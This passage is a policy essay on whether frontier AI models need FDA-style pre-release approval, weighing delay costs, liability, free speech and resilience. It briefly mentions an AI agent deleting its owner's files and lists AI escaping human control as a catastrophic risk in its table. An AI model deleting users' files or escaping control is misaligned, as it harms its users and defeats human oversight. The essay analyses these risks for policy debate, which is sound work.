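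Other opponents of approval stress how different AI is from drugs. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026) calls AI models "information products", closer to publishing than to medicine. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute article, points out that a drug's chemistry is fixed, while a model's behaviour depends on a nearly endless range of inputs. These may be good reasons not to copy the FDA, but they weaken the argument from consistency, because the less AI models resemble drugs, the less reason there is to expect an AI regulator to repeat the FDA's mistakes.

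These critics mainly object to a government veto over releases, and few of them oppose testing itself. The May essay supports voluntary tests and early access for people who defend computer systems, and Castro wants Congress to give CAISI more money. James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter for what he calls the "pro-growth/progress/abundance" camp, responded to the idea of FDA-like approval with "Yikes". But the title of his post, *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026), suggests he would accept published test results.

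### Would anyone notice a delayed model?

People harmed by a drug's delay mostly go unnoticed, though patients sometimes organise. In 1988, more than 1,000 people protested outside the FDA's headquarters for access to experimental AIDS treatments, according to the May essay.

A delayed AI model is much easier to notice than a delayed drug. Its developer loses money and can say so publicly, and customers know what they are missing. Anthropic published its objection to the suspension of Fable 5 on the day the order arrived. Most political pressure in 2026 was also for release. For example, the White House cut the review period in its order from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

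In another case, the government asked OpenAI in late June to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 models because of their hacking abilities. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that only customers the government had cleared could use the models at first, and that OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default". CAISI ran more tests, and the public got the models on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official then denied having given any approval, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". Officials who feared blame only for approving too much would hardly have moved this quickly, though they might well have avoided putting their names to the decision.

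The premise that regulators are blamed more for the harms they allow than for the benefits they delay is therefore weaker for AI than for drugs, at least while the industry is rich and no AI disaster has occurred. A disaster could strengthen it, as thalidomide did for the FDA. Some losses from delay would also remain invisible, such as a medical tool that nobody built because the model it needed came late.

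Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) predicts a different failure in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. He argues that governments care little about harm abroad or after the next election, so they will neglect catastrophic risk, race to build military AI, and use regulation to protect well-organised groups. At a 2023 hearing, Senator Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. A regulator with those priorities would be strict about small harms and lax about large ones, whereas the FDA's critics accuse it of being too strict about drugs for deadly diseases.

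Tabarrok's main example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental reviews of federal projects and now obstructs clean energy. The commenter tlevin replied that some rules backfire but others, such as the Clean Air Act and the ban on leaded petrol, work well, so Tabarrok would need to show that AI rules are likely to resemble the failures. Tabarrok answered that even advocates of narrow, sensible rules spread a fear of AI that others can use to justify bad rules.

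### What do users lose while they wait?

People can keep using the previous AI model if a regulator holds back a new one, whereas patients may have nothing else to take if the FDA holds back the first effective drug for their disease. While Fable 5 was offline, all of Anthropic's models except Fable and Mythos 5 remained available.

That suspension gave researchers a rare chance to measure the effect of losing access to a model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examined developers who used Anthropic's coding tool before, during and after the 19 days without Fable 5. Many switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2 percent on a standard set of programming tasks to Fable's 80.0 percent. Developers got no more work done with Fable. The result was the same for ordinary upgrades, which involved no interruption. The study covers only coding over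 a short period, and measures of output can miss improvements in quality.

The newest model also makes little difference to some office work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models on business case studies and found Fable 5 "nearly indistinguishable" from the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper suggests this may be because Anthropic designed Fable mainly for software engineering.

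People lose more when a regulator blocks a whole product. Italy's data protection regulator forced ChatGPT offline there for most of April 2023, and three studies compared Italian software developers' output with that of developers elsewhere. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that the Italian developers were less likely to release software in the first two business days of the ban, but recovered quickly. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no systematic effect on experienced developers' total output, and small losses on routine tasks such as debugging. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that open-source developers' productivity fell 6.4 percent during the ban and returned to normal afterwards. People rely on AI far more now, so a similar ban would probably do more damage.

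Economists have also tried to value AI by asking people how much money they would accept to give it up. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* describes one such survey, which offered people sums such as $10 or $100 to go without all AI tools for a month. The blogger stevenc81, discussing estimates of this kind, gives a median of $11.40 a month and an average of $124.50, which is higher because a few enthusiasts value AI very highly. Those figures imply a US total of $16 billion or $172 billion a year, so users would lose between $1.3 billion and $14 billion in value in a month without any AI. If one new model provided a tenth of that value, users would lose $130 million to $1.4 billion from a month's delay in its release. The one-tenth share is only an assumption, and the survey leaves out most of the gains to businesses.

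Nobody appears to have estimated how many deaths a delayed AI release has caused, as Gieringer did for drugs. In the closest research, GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that 11 percent of model releases came late or not at all to the European Union, and 7 percent to Britain. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, although developers could build on it immediately. Neither market requires approval before release, so companies may hold products back because of other rules or for commercial reasons.

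### How much medicine depends on the newest model?

Some of the medical benefits that critics list come from specialised tools. For example, Ginn's *Washington Should Let America's AI Flourish* cites a tool that predicts 130 diseases from one night of sleep. A test of frontier models for hacking ability would not cover such a tool. The FDA already regulates many AI products that diagnose or treat patients, so its rules are a more direct target for critics of medical delay. General models also translate records and answer patients' questions, but their previous versions can usually do most of that too.

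Drug discovery may depend more on the newest model. If a drug company couldn't find a particular compound without it, a 30-day wait for the model would delay the drug by 30 days. For a drug that prevents 2,000 deaths a year, that delay would mean about 160 deaths. But the government could let medical researchers use a model during its review, as it lets operators of critical infrastructure use one early. The filters that block some of biologists' requests may matter more to them than the delay, because the filters remain after release.

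The harm from short delays to many models could still add up. Suppose AI eventually prevents 100,000 American deaths a year, and reviews make every model arrive 30 days late. Each improvement would then start saving lives 30 days later, and the total loss would be 30 days of the final benefit, or about 8,200 deaths (100,000 × 30 ÷ 365). A lag of seven and a half years would lead to 750,000 deaths. The 100,000 figure is only an illustration, but Andreessen is right in principle that even a short delay would lead to many deaths if AI saves enough lives.

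The loss would be much larger if each review also delayed work on the next model. Suppose a company releases a model every four months and can't start on the next one until the last is out. Adding a month to each cycle would cut its output over five years from 15 models to 12, leaving users a year behind. In practice, developers can keep using an unreleased model, including to build its successor. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by Encode, sees this as a problem with barriers to release. She says many of the most worrying risks come from use inside the companies, and a longer wait would give outside experts less chance to study the model.

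### Thirty days or eight years

The May essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model is typically in use. The first figure includes years of laboratory research before a company asks the FDA for anything. A drug candidate typically spends 7 to 8 years in the regulatory pipeline, about 90 times as long as the 30-day review in the June order.

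The table compares several delays with the commercial life of a model, using the essay's figure of 10 to 15 months.

| Delay | Length | Compared with a model's commercial life |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered release of GPT-5.6 | 13 days | 3–4% |
| Review period some in industry wanted | 14 days | 3–5% |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | 19 days | 4–6% |
| Maximum review under the June order | 30 days | 7–10% |
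| Maximum review in the cancelled May draft | 90 days | 20–30% |
| FDA review of a drug application | 6–10 months | 40–100% |
| Drug regulatory pipeline | 7–8 years | 6 to 10 times as long |

A review as long as the one for drugs would be absurd for AI, because every model would be obsolete before anyone could use it. A 30-day review is a much smaller burden, and it may delay release by less than 30 days because the developer can do its own final checks in the same period. For example, OpenAI planned two more weeks of testing by people before it released GPT-5.6 to everyone, about as long as the staggered release lasted.

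Drug trials are slow mainly because researchers must wait to see what happens to patients, but developers can speed up many AI tests by using more computers. OpenAI used 700,000 hours of processor time to attack GPT-5.6's defences, work that 10,000 processors could finish in less than three days. Trials that measure how much a model helps people are slower, but they don't usually take years.

How long a review lasts also depends on what the developer has to prove. Lyons doubts that any government programme could certify a general-purpose model as "safe", since even the model's developers can't predict all its failures. If a regulator insisted on proof of safety for every possible use, the review might never end. A review that checked only for a few dangerous abilities, such as hacking, could finish much sooner, but passing it would not mean that the model was safe in other ways. The objection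 that a general-purpose tool has no single use to test is therefore strong against a broad safety standard but fairly weak against a narrow one.

### Large firms and small ones

Lyons and the May essay warn that approval would protect the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand delays. Lyons suggests this may help explain why Altman asked Congress for licensing in 2023, though he doesn't doubt Altman's sincerity about safety. Drug development supports the general point, since a start-up can rarely pay for a large phase III trial on its own.

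For AI, the size of the problem depends on which models the rule covers and what the tests cost. Most start-ups would never train a model that reached the June order's threshold for hacking ability, and those that build products on another company's model would not have to test it again. But a university or small company that trained a covered model would face the same review as OpenAI with far less money. If the government ran and paid for the tests, the main burden would be the wait. Under a proposal like Hinton's, the cost of the evidence would be a much bigger obstacle.

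The wait can matter even to a large company. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, argues in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that developers recoup much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay shortens that period. This argument is most convincing when the government delays one company and not its rivals. If every developer faces the same 30-day review, each keeps roughly the same time in the lead. But foreign rivals would not face the review, and Castro expects them to benefit.

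### Free speech and political pressure

The First Amendment generally forbids prior restraint, which means requiring people to get the government's permission before they say or publish something. Castro and the May essay argue that requiring approval for AI models could violate this rule, because the models produce text and other expression. Castro adds that even the narrow requirement that former national security officials submit their books for review has led to years of disputes.

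The free-speech objection is at least partly independent of the critics' complaints about the FDA, because drugs aren't speech. Someone could admire the FDA and still think a government veto over AI models unconstitutional. The objection applies to short reviews as well as long ones, just as a newspaper would object to needing a licence even if getting one took only a day. What the government tests for also matters. A rule against models that give "harmful" information would give officials much more control over opinion than a rule against releasing models that can break into power stations, which restricts something the software does. In comments on a bill that would combine voluntary standards with outside audits, the Cato Institute recommends keeping the rules neutral about content and limiting them to a short list of catastrophic harms. Testing without a veto would largely avoid the problem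 of prior restraint, although a requirement to publish the results could raise other free-speech questions.

Officials could also use a veto to punish companies they dislike. Castro points to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, in which the government would have had far more leverage if it could have held up the company's releases. Keeping the review short would not prevent this either, since an official could still threaten to refuse permission on the last day.

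The events of June persuaded at least one critic that informal control can be worse than formal approval. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, calls FDA-style approval "deeply flawed" but says it at least offers a known process, technical grounds for decisions and oversight by Congress. Anthropic had none of these in June. Londoño wants Congress to set clear rules limited to significant risks. So if the government will intervene anyway, a formal testing law may be better than no law, even for someone who distrusts the FDA.

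### Safety tests and proof of benefit

The best-known economic evidence against the FDA concerns a 1962 law that required proof of efficacy, which nobody proposes requiring for frontier models. Peltzman compared the years after the law with earlier years, when the FDA already reviewed drugs for safety under a 60-day deadline. His results therefore suggest that the law's additional requirements did harm, but not that a short safety review did.

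In an online discussion, Maxwell Tabarrok said that he would make the FDA's efficacy tests "completely non-binding", but that he had not argued for removing its safety tests. AI developers don't have to prove that their models are useful, and the June order doesn't call for such proof. A critic who objects mainly to requiring proof of efficacy can therefore accept a short safety test for AI without contradiction.

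The warnings about mass deaths from delay, obsolete models and ruinous costs for small firms apply mainly to an approval process that is long or requires very expensive evidence. They apply much less to a 30-day test for specific dangers, if it stays short. The objections about speech and political pressure apply to any veto, however quick, but much less to testing without one. Critics who object to needing permission at all have a reason to oppose even a fast AI regulator, whether or not they are right about how many people the FDA's delays have killed.

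## Does harm to third parties break the analogy?

A cancer patient who takes an unproven drug mainly risks her own health, and she can refuse it. If a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, or a terrorist uses one to design a pathogen, the victims never agreed to the risk. People who want freer access to drugs and stricter checks on AI often point to this difference. Both views can follow from the principle that adults may risk their own lives but need a stronger justification for risking other people's.

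How well third-party harm distinguishes AI from drugs depends on why someone objects to the FDA. If they object because patients have a right to decide for themselves, the distinction is straightforward, because nobody has a similar right to endanger strangers. Other critics object because they think delay kills more people than it saves, and they count a death the same whether or not the victim consented. They can still treat AI differently, because a patient has good reason to weigh a drug's risks against its benefits, whereas an AI company and its customers gain from a release and can ignore most of the harm to outsiders. But these critics also have to count the downsides of a check on AI.

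### Deregulators who want checks on AI

Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, opposes "literally almost all AI regulation". In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), he rejects new laws on algorithmic discrimination, addiction and pricing, and says he would delete entire areas of existing law outside AI. His one exception is for catastrophic risks, by which he means extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing an advanced model. He doubts that AI might itself decide to kill or enslave humanity, and he leaves that scenario out of the exception.

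Ball gives four reasons for the exception. Catastrophes are very bad, and protecting people from attack is a large part of why states exist. Companies have little incentive to prevent a harm much bigger than they could pay for. Finally, security agencies will step in anyway once a model can be used as a weapon, and Ball fears that they will try to keep frontier AI for themselves. He therefore wants the law to define the state's role narrowly, with private bodies between the government and the developers. He thinks the fourth reason may be the most important. It has little to do with consent and would apply even if officials overestimated the danger.

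Ball returned to the subject in *Leviathan Waking* (2026), written after the suspension of Fable 5. He imagines an America with a large drug industry but no FDA, where officials who have never regulated drugs ban a drug indefinitely because it put a handful of patients in hospital. The real FDA can refuse a drug only for reasons set out in law. It must explain its objections in writing, and the company can appeal, eventually to the courts. Ball wants a law that restrains the government as well as AI companies, though he says he is not asking for an "FDA for AI".

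Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants stricter rules for AI and looser ones for drugs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he proposes that outside evaluators test frontier models for a few severe dangers and that the government be able to block a release. His preferred template is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He also worries that the FDA will be too slow for the drugs AI helps discover, and suggests that it set standards now for accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests, dose-finding studies and control groups.

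Amodei treats AI and drugs differently mainly because of what he expects from each, rather than because of consent. He expects AI itself to create dangers that emerge fast and that nobody has handled before. He forecasts that drugs designed with AI will be safer and more effective than today's, so a system built on the assumption that most candidates fail would be too sceptical of them. If AI-designed drugs turn out to fail as often as others, this argument for faster approval no longer holds, but the argument from consent is unaffected.

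Amodei also has a commercial interest in both proposals. Anthropic could sell more to drug companies if their products reached patients sooner, and a testing law might be harder on smaller rivals than on Anthropic. The company has promised substantial money to promote its legislative proposals. David Sacks, quoted in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, accuses it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it is trying to shape the rules to suit itself. But the law Amodei wants would let the government block Anthropic's own models, and the government forced two of them offline within days of his essay. His interest is a good reason to check his claims about the danger, but it doesn't explain why people without a stake in the company agree with him.

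Derek Thompson, who co-wrote *Abundance*, asks in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the car, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued a year earlier. He grants that the evidence on jobs and growth fits their view so far, but he questions whether the view holds for AI that improves itself. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". In a reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say Thompson concludes that AI is abnormal because its dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers, and that this could justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They also say he remains vague about what the restrictions would be.

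Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and long-standing critic of the FDA, goes further than Ball. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (2026), he says that requiring the leading companies to get permission before releasing their largest models would be good, and may already be necessary, if the rules were formal and hard to abuse. He wrote this in May, after the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos Preview to more companies. Mowshowitz accepts the usual objections that the public would get the benefits later, well-connected firms would exploit the process, and foreign customers would have more reason to avoid American models. He thinks the requirement would be worth these drawbacks, though he expected the administration to handle it badly.

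This combination of views is not rare. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, writes in *Ninety-five theses on AI* that someone can be an "accelerationist" about housing, transport and healthcare and still worry about future AI. He thinks restricting abilities that are already cheap and widespread is pointless in a free society, but he notes that releasing an exotic animal into the wild is a felony.

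### Drugs harm outsiders, and AI harms its users

The contrast between a consenting patient and an unsuspecting victim is not always clear, because other medicines besides thalidomide and vaccines also affect people other than the patient. When people overuse antibiotics, resistant bacteria spread to others who never took the drugs, and addictive painkillers end up with people who have no prescription.

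Regulators mostly deal with harms to third parties by controlling how people use a drug instead of keeping it off the market. Patients need a prescription for most antibiotics. Isotretinoin, an acne drug, causes severe birth defects, so American patients who could become pregnant must take pregnancy tests before they can get it. Anthropic's filters on Fable and its vetting of people who want Mythos work similarly. Such harms can therefore justify conditions on use without justifying a ban on release.

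Consent to a drug also means less when nobody knows the risks. Patients can make an informed choice about an approved drug largely because the FDA required the manufacturer to run trials. A dying patient may reasonably accept an unknown risk, but someone with a mild illness who trusts an advertisement is in a weaker position to do so.

Many of AI's harms fall on the people who use it. A chatbot may give bad medical advice, or an AI agent may delete its owner's files. These users chose the product, much as a patient chooses a drug, so harm to third parties doesn't justify a government veto in these cases. A critic who trusts patients to judge an experimental cancer treatment would need some other reason to think adults can't judge a chatbot.

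Not every harm to a third party calls for approval before release. Job applicants wrongly rejected by an employer's software are third parties who didn't agree to its use. Ball still opposes new AI rules on discrimination, because he thinks existing law will deal with most ordinary problems. He makes an exception for harms too large for existing law to remedy, a much narrower category than harm to third parties.

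Everyone regularly imposes small risks on strangers. Aircraft fly over houses without the owners' consent, and occasionally crash. If people needed the consent of everyone they might endanger, they could hardly do anything. The case for stopping an AI release must therefore depend on the size and likelihood of the harm, as well as on who suffers it.

### When lawsuits are not enough

Economists' usual remedy for harm to third parties is to make whoever causes it pay. A company that expects to pay for all the damage it does has a reason to prevent it, and no official has to decide in advance what is safe. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules will work better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs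 to run.

For frontier AI, some of these factors favour lawsuits and others favour regulation. Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, which favours lawsuits. The likelihood of being sued favours regulation, since victims may never learn which model an attacker used, and a court might not hold the developer responsible for a stranger's crime. Lawsuits cost little until something goes wrong, but only a few companies build frontier models, so testing them all need not cost much either. Whether a developer could pay damages depends on the harm. Anthropic could easily compensate one business for a software failure, but not the victims of a pandemic.

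A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay for the harm it might cause, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little. In Ball's example, an attacker uses a model from Anthropic, which he values at $800 billion, to do $5 trillion of damage. Suppose a safeguard would reduce the chance of that attack from 3 percent to 2 percent. The safeguard is worth 1 percent of $5 trillion to society, or $50 billion. But the company can lose at most $800 billion, so the safeguard saves it only $8 billion in expected damages. If it costs $20 billion, a company that cares only about money won't buy it.

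A higher valuation might not change the decision. If the company were worth twice as much, the safeguard would save it $16 billion, which is still too little to justify it. Even that figure is an overestimate, because most of a company's market value consists of hoped-for profits that would vanish after such a disaster.

The result above depends on strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts considered the safeguard reasonable, buying it would free the company from liability. At Ball's valuation, that would save it 3 percent of $800 billion, or $24 billion, so the $20 billion safeguard would be worth buying. A negligence rule can therefore protect the public fairly well against harms that a company couldn't pay for, provided that courts know what reasonable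 care involves and victims can prove who was careless.

Ball has proposed something similar. As *Liability for misuse of models* describes it, the government would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers that chose to meet them would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Developers would not need permission to release a model. But the protection is worth only as much as a company could otherwise lose, so the scheme would probably attract large, established companies more than start-ups that could go bankrupt instead of paying damages.

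Compulsory insurance is another possibility. If an insurer could judge a developer's safety accurately, it would charge a reckless company more, and the company would pay for its risks before any disaster. A 1 percent chance of $5 trillion in damage would call for a premium of about $50 billion. It is hard to see who could sell such a policy, and some large insurers have already tried to exclude AI from ordinary corporate cover. If the insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones, insurance may make things worse, because the developer no longer pays for its own mistakes. Insurance would also be useless against human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim. The closest equivalent would be to charge developers in advance, in proportion to that risk.

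*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better. Using both generally works best, because regulators lack full information and companies can escape paying for harm. An earlier draft (Shavell 1983) concludes that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment should face direct regulation.

### Testing, approval and liability together

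The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles modelled how these remedies would work for AI, and their conclusions changed between versions. The first version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), assumes that a developer chooses how novel to make its product, and that more novel AI is more useful but its harm to outsiders is harder to predict. The developer can test the product on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone, which the economists call beta testing.

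They find that requiring approval is not enough. An approved model can still do some harm to outsiders that the developer doesn't pay for, so the developer builds something riskier than society would want. Making the developer liable for all harm solves the problem if it can pay, but fails if the law limits its losses. Even then, combining mandatory tests with liability comes close to the ideal result without giving the regulator a veto, as long as testing is cheap. The tests show which models are harmful, and the developer withdraws those models to avoid paying for the damage.

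In Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024), Sergio Rebelo nevertheless said that such a system would be "very similar to how drug approval works". He would let regulators exempt minor updates. He said that testing every small change would be like running a new clinical trial because a company had changed the colour of an aspirin.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), the later version, allows for developers who are more optimistic about the risks than the regulator is. Suppose, to simplify, that each user would pay $100 for a model and each additional user causes $150 of expected harm to other people. Society would be better off without the model, but an unregulated developer releases it because the developer bears almost none of the harm.

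| Rule | What the developer expects to earn per user | Does it release the model? |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $100 | Yes |
| Full liability, and it agrees that the harm is $150 | –$50 | No |
| Full liability, but it expects only $60 of harm | $40 | Yes |
| Liability up to its revenue, for a 1% chance of $15,000 of harm | $99 | Yes |

In the last row, the expected harm is still $150, but the developer can lose at most the $100 it earned. Since the chance of losing it is 1 percent, the developer's expected loss is only $1.

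The regulator could instead tax the model in advance. But to set the right tax, it would have to know what each developer believes, and developers could lower their bills by pretending to be more worried than they are. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a two-stage rule. If the risk is small enough, the regulator allows an immediate release. Otherwise it limits the model to a trial group, then approves or withdraws it depending on the results. In their model, this rule produces the best possible outcome. The regulator learns more from a larger trial group, but a larger group also exposes the public to more harm, and a developer left to itself would choose a group that was too large. They cite Project Glasswing as an example of a company restricting a release to learn about the risks.

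The two versions differ on approval partly because the later one assumes that the AI already exists, so developers no longer choose how risky to make it. In practice, companies probably both build riskier products than society would want and underestimate the danger. If so, a regulator would need liability as well as a veto.

A critic of the FDA can reasonably object that the model assumes away the main problem. Its regulator has no political bias, weighs benefits and harms equally, and has beliefs that are correct by definition. If a real regulator expects $150 of harm and the true figure is $60, its veto destroys $40 of value for every user. The model shows that a competent regulator could do better than lawsuits, but not that a real one would. Trials can also miss rare events. Beta testing might reveal that an AI model helps with everyday fraud, but the testers are unlikely to include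 the one user in many millions who wants to start a pandemic.

The same calculation should include benefits to outsiders. When a company uses AI to fix a flaw in widely used software, it protects people who have never paid for the model. If each user in the example also brought other people $60 of benefits, the total gain of $160 would exceed the $150 of harm, and releasing the model would then be worthwhile. A regulator that tested only for dangers would overlook these benefits and wrongly block the release.

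The later paper also covers users who misjudge the harm to themselves, for instance because a product exploits their lack of self-control. They pay more for the product than it is worth to them, so the developer has even less reason to hold it back. This is a case for regulation even when no third party is harmed. But it is close to the traditional case for the FDA, so people who reject paternalism about drugs can't easily rely on it.

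### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that criminals could misuse AI. Unlike a business, an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a workforce before using a new model, so slow adoption offers no protection. They disagree with Thompson about the remedy, and would rather invest in resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, than stop companies from releasing models.

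Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on a predicted harm instead of a demonstrated one, restricts people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be, especially if a less restrictive measure would work. The suspension of Fable 5, which came after they wrote, arguably had all three. A testing law passed by Congress would have only the first two. They see little wrong with voluntary tests before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

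Kapoor and Narayanan's main practical objection is that restrictions won't hold. Governments have used decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and this was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the basic techniques are public and rivals can catch up within months. To keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, a government would eventually have to control models that anyone can download, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. They also worry that each new technology would permanently expand government power.

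They offer two examples of overreach from the 1990s. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. The final law covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. In the second example, the government restricted exports of encryption software, tried to require a back door for investigators, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

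Cybersecurity is Kapoor and Narayanan's best example of resilience. When computer worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, governments did not restrict access to the internet. Companies improved their browsers and operating systems, fixed flaws faster, and paid people to report new ones. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a superhuman scale. Defenders benefited most, partly because they know their own systems better than an attacker does. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, with teenagers able to knock major websites offline, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time. They want public money to test and repair those systems with AI.

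In biology, they point out that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make those harder to get by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and hiring experts to look for gaps. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments have neglected resilience because it requires many agencies to cooperate, and decades of accumulated procedure have left the American state bad at that. Stopping one company is far easier. The argument is awkward for Thompson because *Abundance* makes much the same complaint about American government. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a government that doesn't prepare will end up imposing harsher and less effective restrictions.

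They argue persuasively that a veto can't be the only defence. But they also count it as an advantage that resilience costs AI companies nothing, which leaves hospitals and taxpayers to pay for protection against a risk from which the companies profit. Economists want liability to solve this problem. A tax on developers could pay for the defences instead. The history of security tools is also less reassuring than it seems, because the older tools mainly found flaws, while Mythos Preview could also exploit them.

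Even a short delay can be useful. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can gain a few months at most, but that could be enough time to repair a lot of software, if someone uses it for that. Delay and resilience can therefore support each other, as they were meant to in Project Glasswing.

### Which AI risks justify a check before release?

Harm to third parties is a good reason for a check before release only when the developer could not pay for the damage and other defences would come too late. Most AI risks don't meet both conditions.

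| Risk | Who suffers most | Could the developer pay? | Remedy the argument best supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice to a user | The user | Usually | Warnings and ordinary liability |
| Unfair hiring software | Job applicants | Usually | Discrimination law |
| Fraud with AI-written messages | Strangers, often in small amounts | Usually, if they can trace the model | Policing, liability and checks by banks |
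| Cyberattack on one company | The company and its customers | Often | Liability and better security |
| Cyberattack on many critical systems | The general public | No | A short test and a head start for defenders |
| Engineered pandemic | Anyone | No | A test with power to block release, plus controls on materials |
| AI that escapes human control | Anyone | No | Tests that start before the company uses the model itself |

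The table sets aside how likely each event is, which also affects whether a delay is worthwhile.

The case for blocking a release outright is stronger for pandemics than for cyberattacks. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, and the fix protects everyone who installs it. Even with Operation Warp Speed, the first COVID-19 vaccinations came eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was available. Amodei likewise notes that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. Controls on DNA orders would reduce that advantage, but an attacker might need only one supplier that ignored them.

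If an AI model might escape human control, checking it only at release could be too late, because the company's own staff will already have been using it for weeks or months. Drug approval is a better comparison here than it first seems, because a company needs the FDA's agreement before its first human trial as well as before it sells the drug.

It also matters whether anyone can undo the release. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so a regulator can let some doubtful cases through and watch what happens. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Guerreiro and colleagues find that if a release is irreversible, the regulator should allow it when the expected benefits exceed the expected harm and forbid it otherwise. The argument for requiring permission before release is therefore strongest for downloadable models,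 but many of the best ones come from China, where an American regulator could not stop their release.

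## How likely must a catastrophe be to justify a delay?

Critics of the FDA multiply the lives a drug would save each day by the number of days the agency holds it back. Anyone who accepts that method can apply it to a test for AI models, as long as they also count the lives the test might save. The result is a break-even probability, which is how likely a catastrophe must be to justify the delay.

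### The break-even probability

The calculation has five inputs:

- *B* is the number of lives lost per day of delay, because the new model would have saved people whom existing models can't.
- *d* is the number of days of delay.
- *p* is the chance that the model causes a catastrophe if its developer releases it without the test.
- *L* is the number of lives lost in that catastrophe.
- *q* is the chance that testing prevents it.

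Without the test, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With the test, it is (1 − *q*) × *p* × *L*, plus the *B* × *d* lives lost during the wait. Testing therefore pays when

*q* × *p* × *L* > *B* × *d*

and the break-even probability is

*p* = *B* × *d* ÷ (*q* × *L*)

Nobody has good figures for most of these inputs, so the numbers below are only illustrative. Suppose a new model would save 100 lives a day, and a 30-day test has an even chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill a million people. About 3,000 people would die because of the delay, so the break-even probability of catastrophe is 3,000 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000,000), or 0.6 percent. If the catastrophe would kill only 10,000 people, the break-even probability is 60 percent.

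A figure of 100 lives a day is fairly generous to opponents of testing. It comes to 36,500 lives a year, about as many as 18 drugs would save if each prevented 2,000 deaths, and the new model would have to save that many more than the old one already does.

The 0.6 percent applies to each release. A company that releases 15 models in five years, each with a 0.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, has about a 9 percent chance of causing at least one. On these figures, someone who thinks the total risk is much lower than that should reject a 30-day test of every model, but might still want to test the few models with the most dangerous abilities.

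Tests also give false alarms. If one safe model in ten fails and the regulator holds it for another 180 days, the expected delay rises from 30 days to about 48 (30 + 0.1 × 180), and the break-even probability rises to about 0.96 percent. If half of all safe models fail, the expected delay is 120 days and the break-even probability is 2.4 percent. A regulator that fears blame for wrongful approval would probably raise many false alarms, so the calculation should also account for the incentives that worry the critics.

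### The same sum for a drug

An extra eighteen-month trial for a drug that would prevent 2,000 deaths a year also means 3,000 more deaths. But a drug usually harms patients one at a time, so doctors can notice the problem and the regulator can withdraw the drug. If a dangerous drug killed 5 people a day for 200 days before anyone noticed, *L* would be only 1,000, so even a perfect trial would prevent fewer deaths than the delay would cause.

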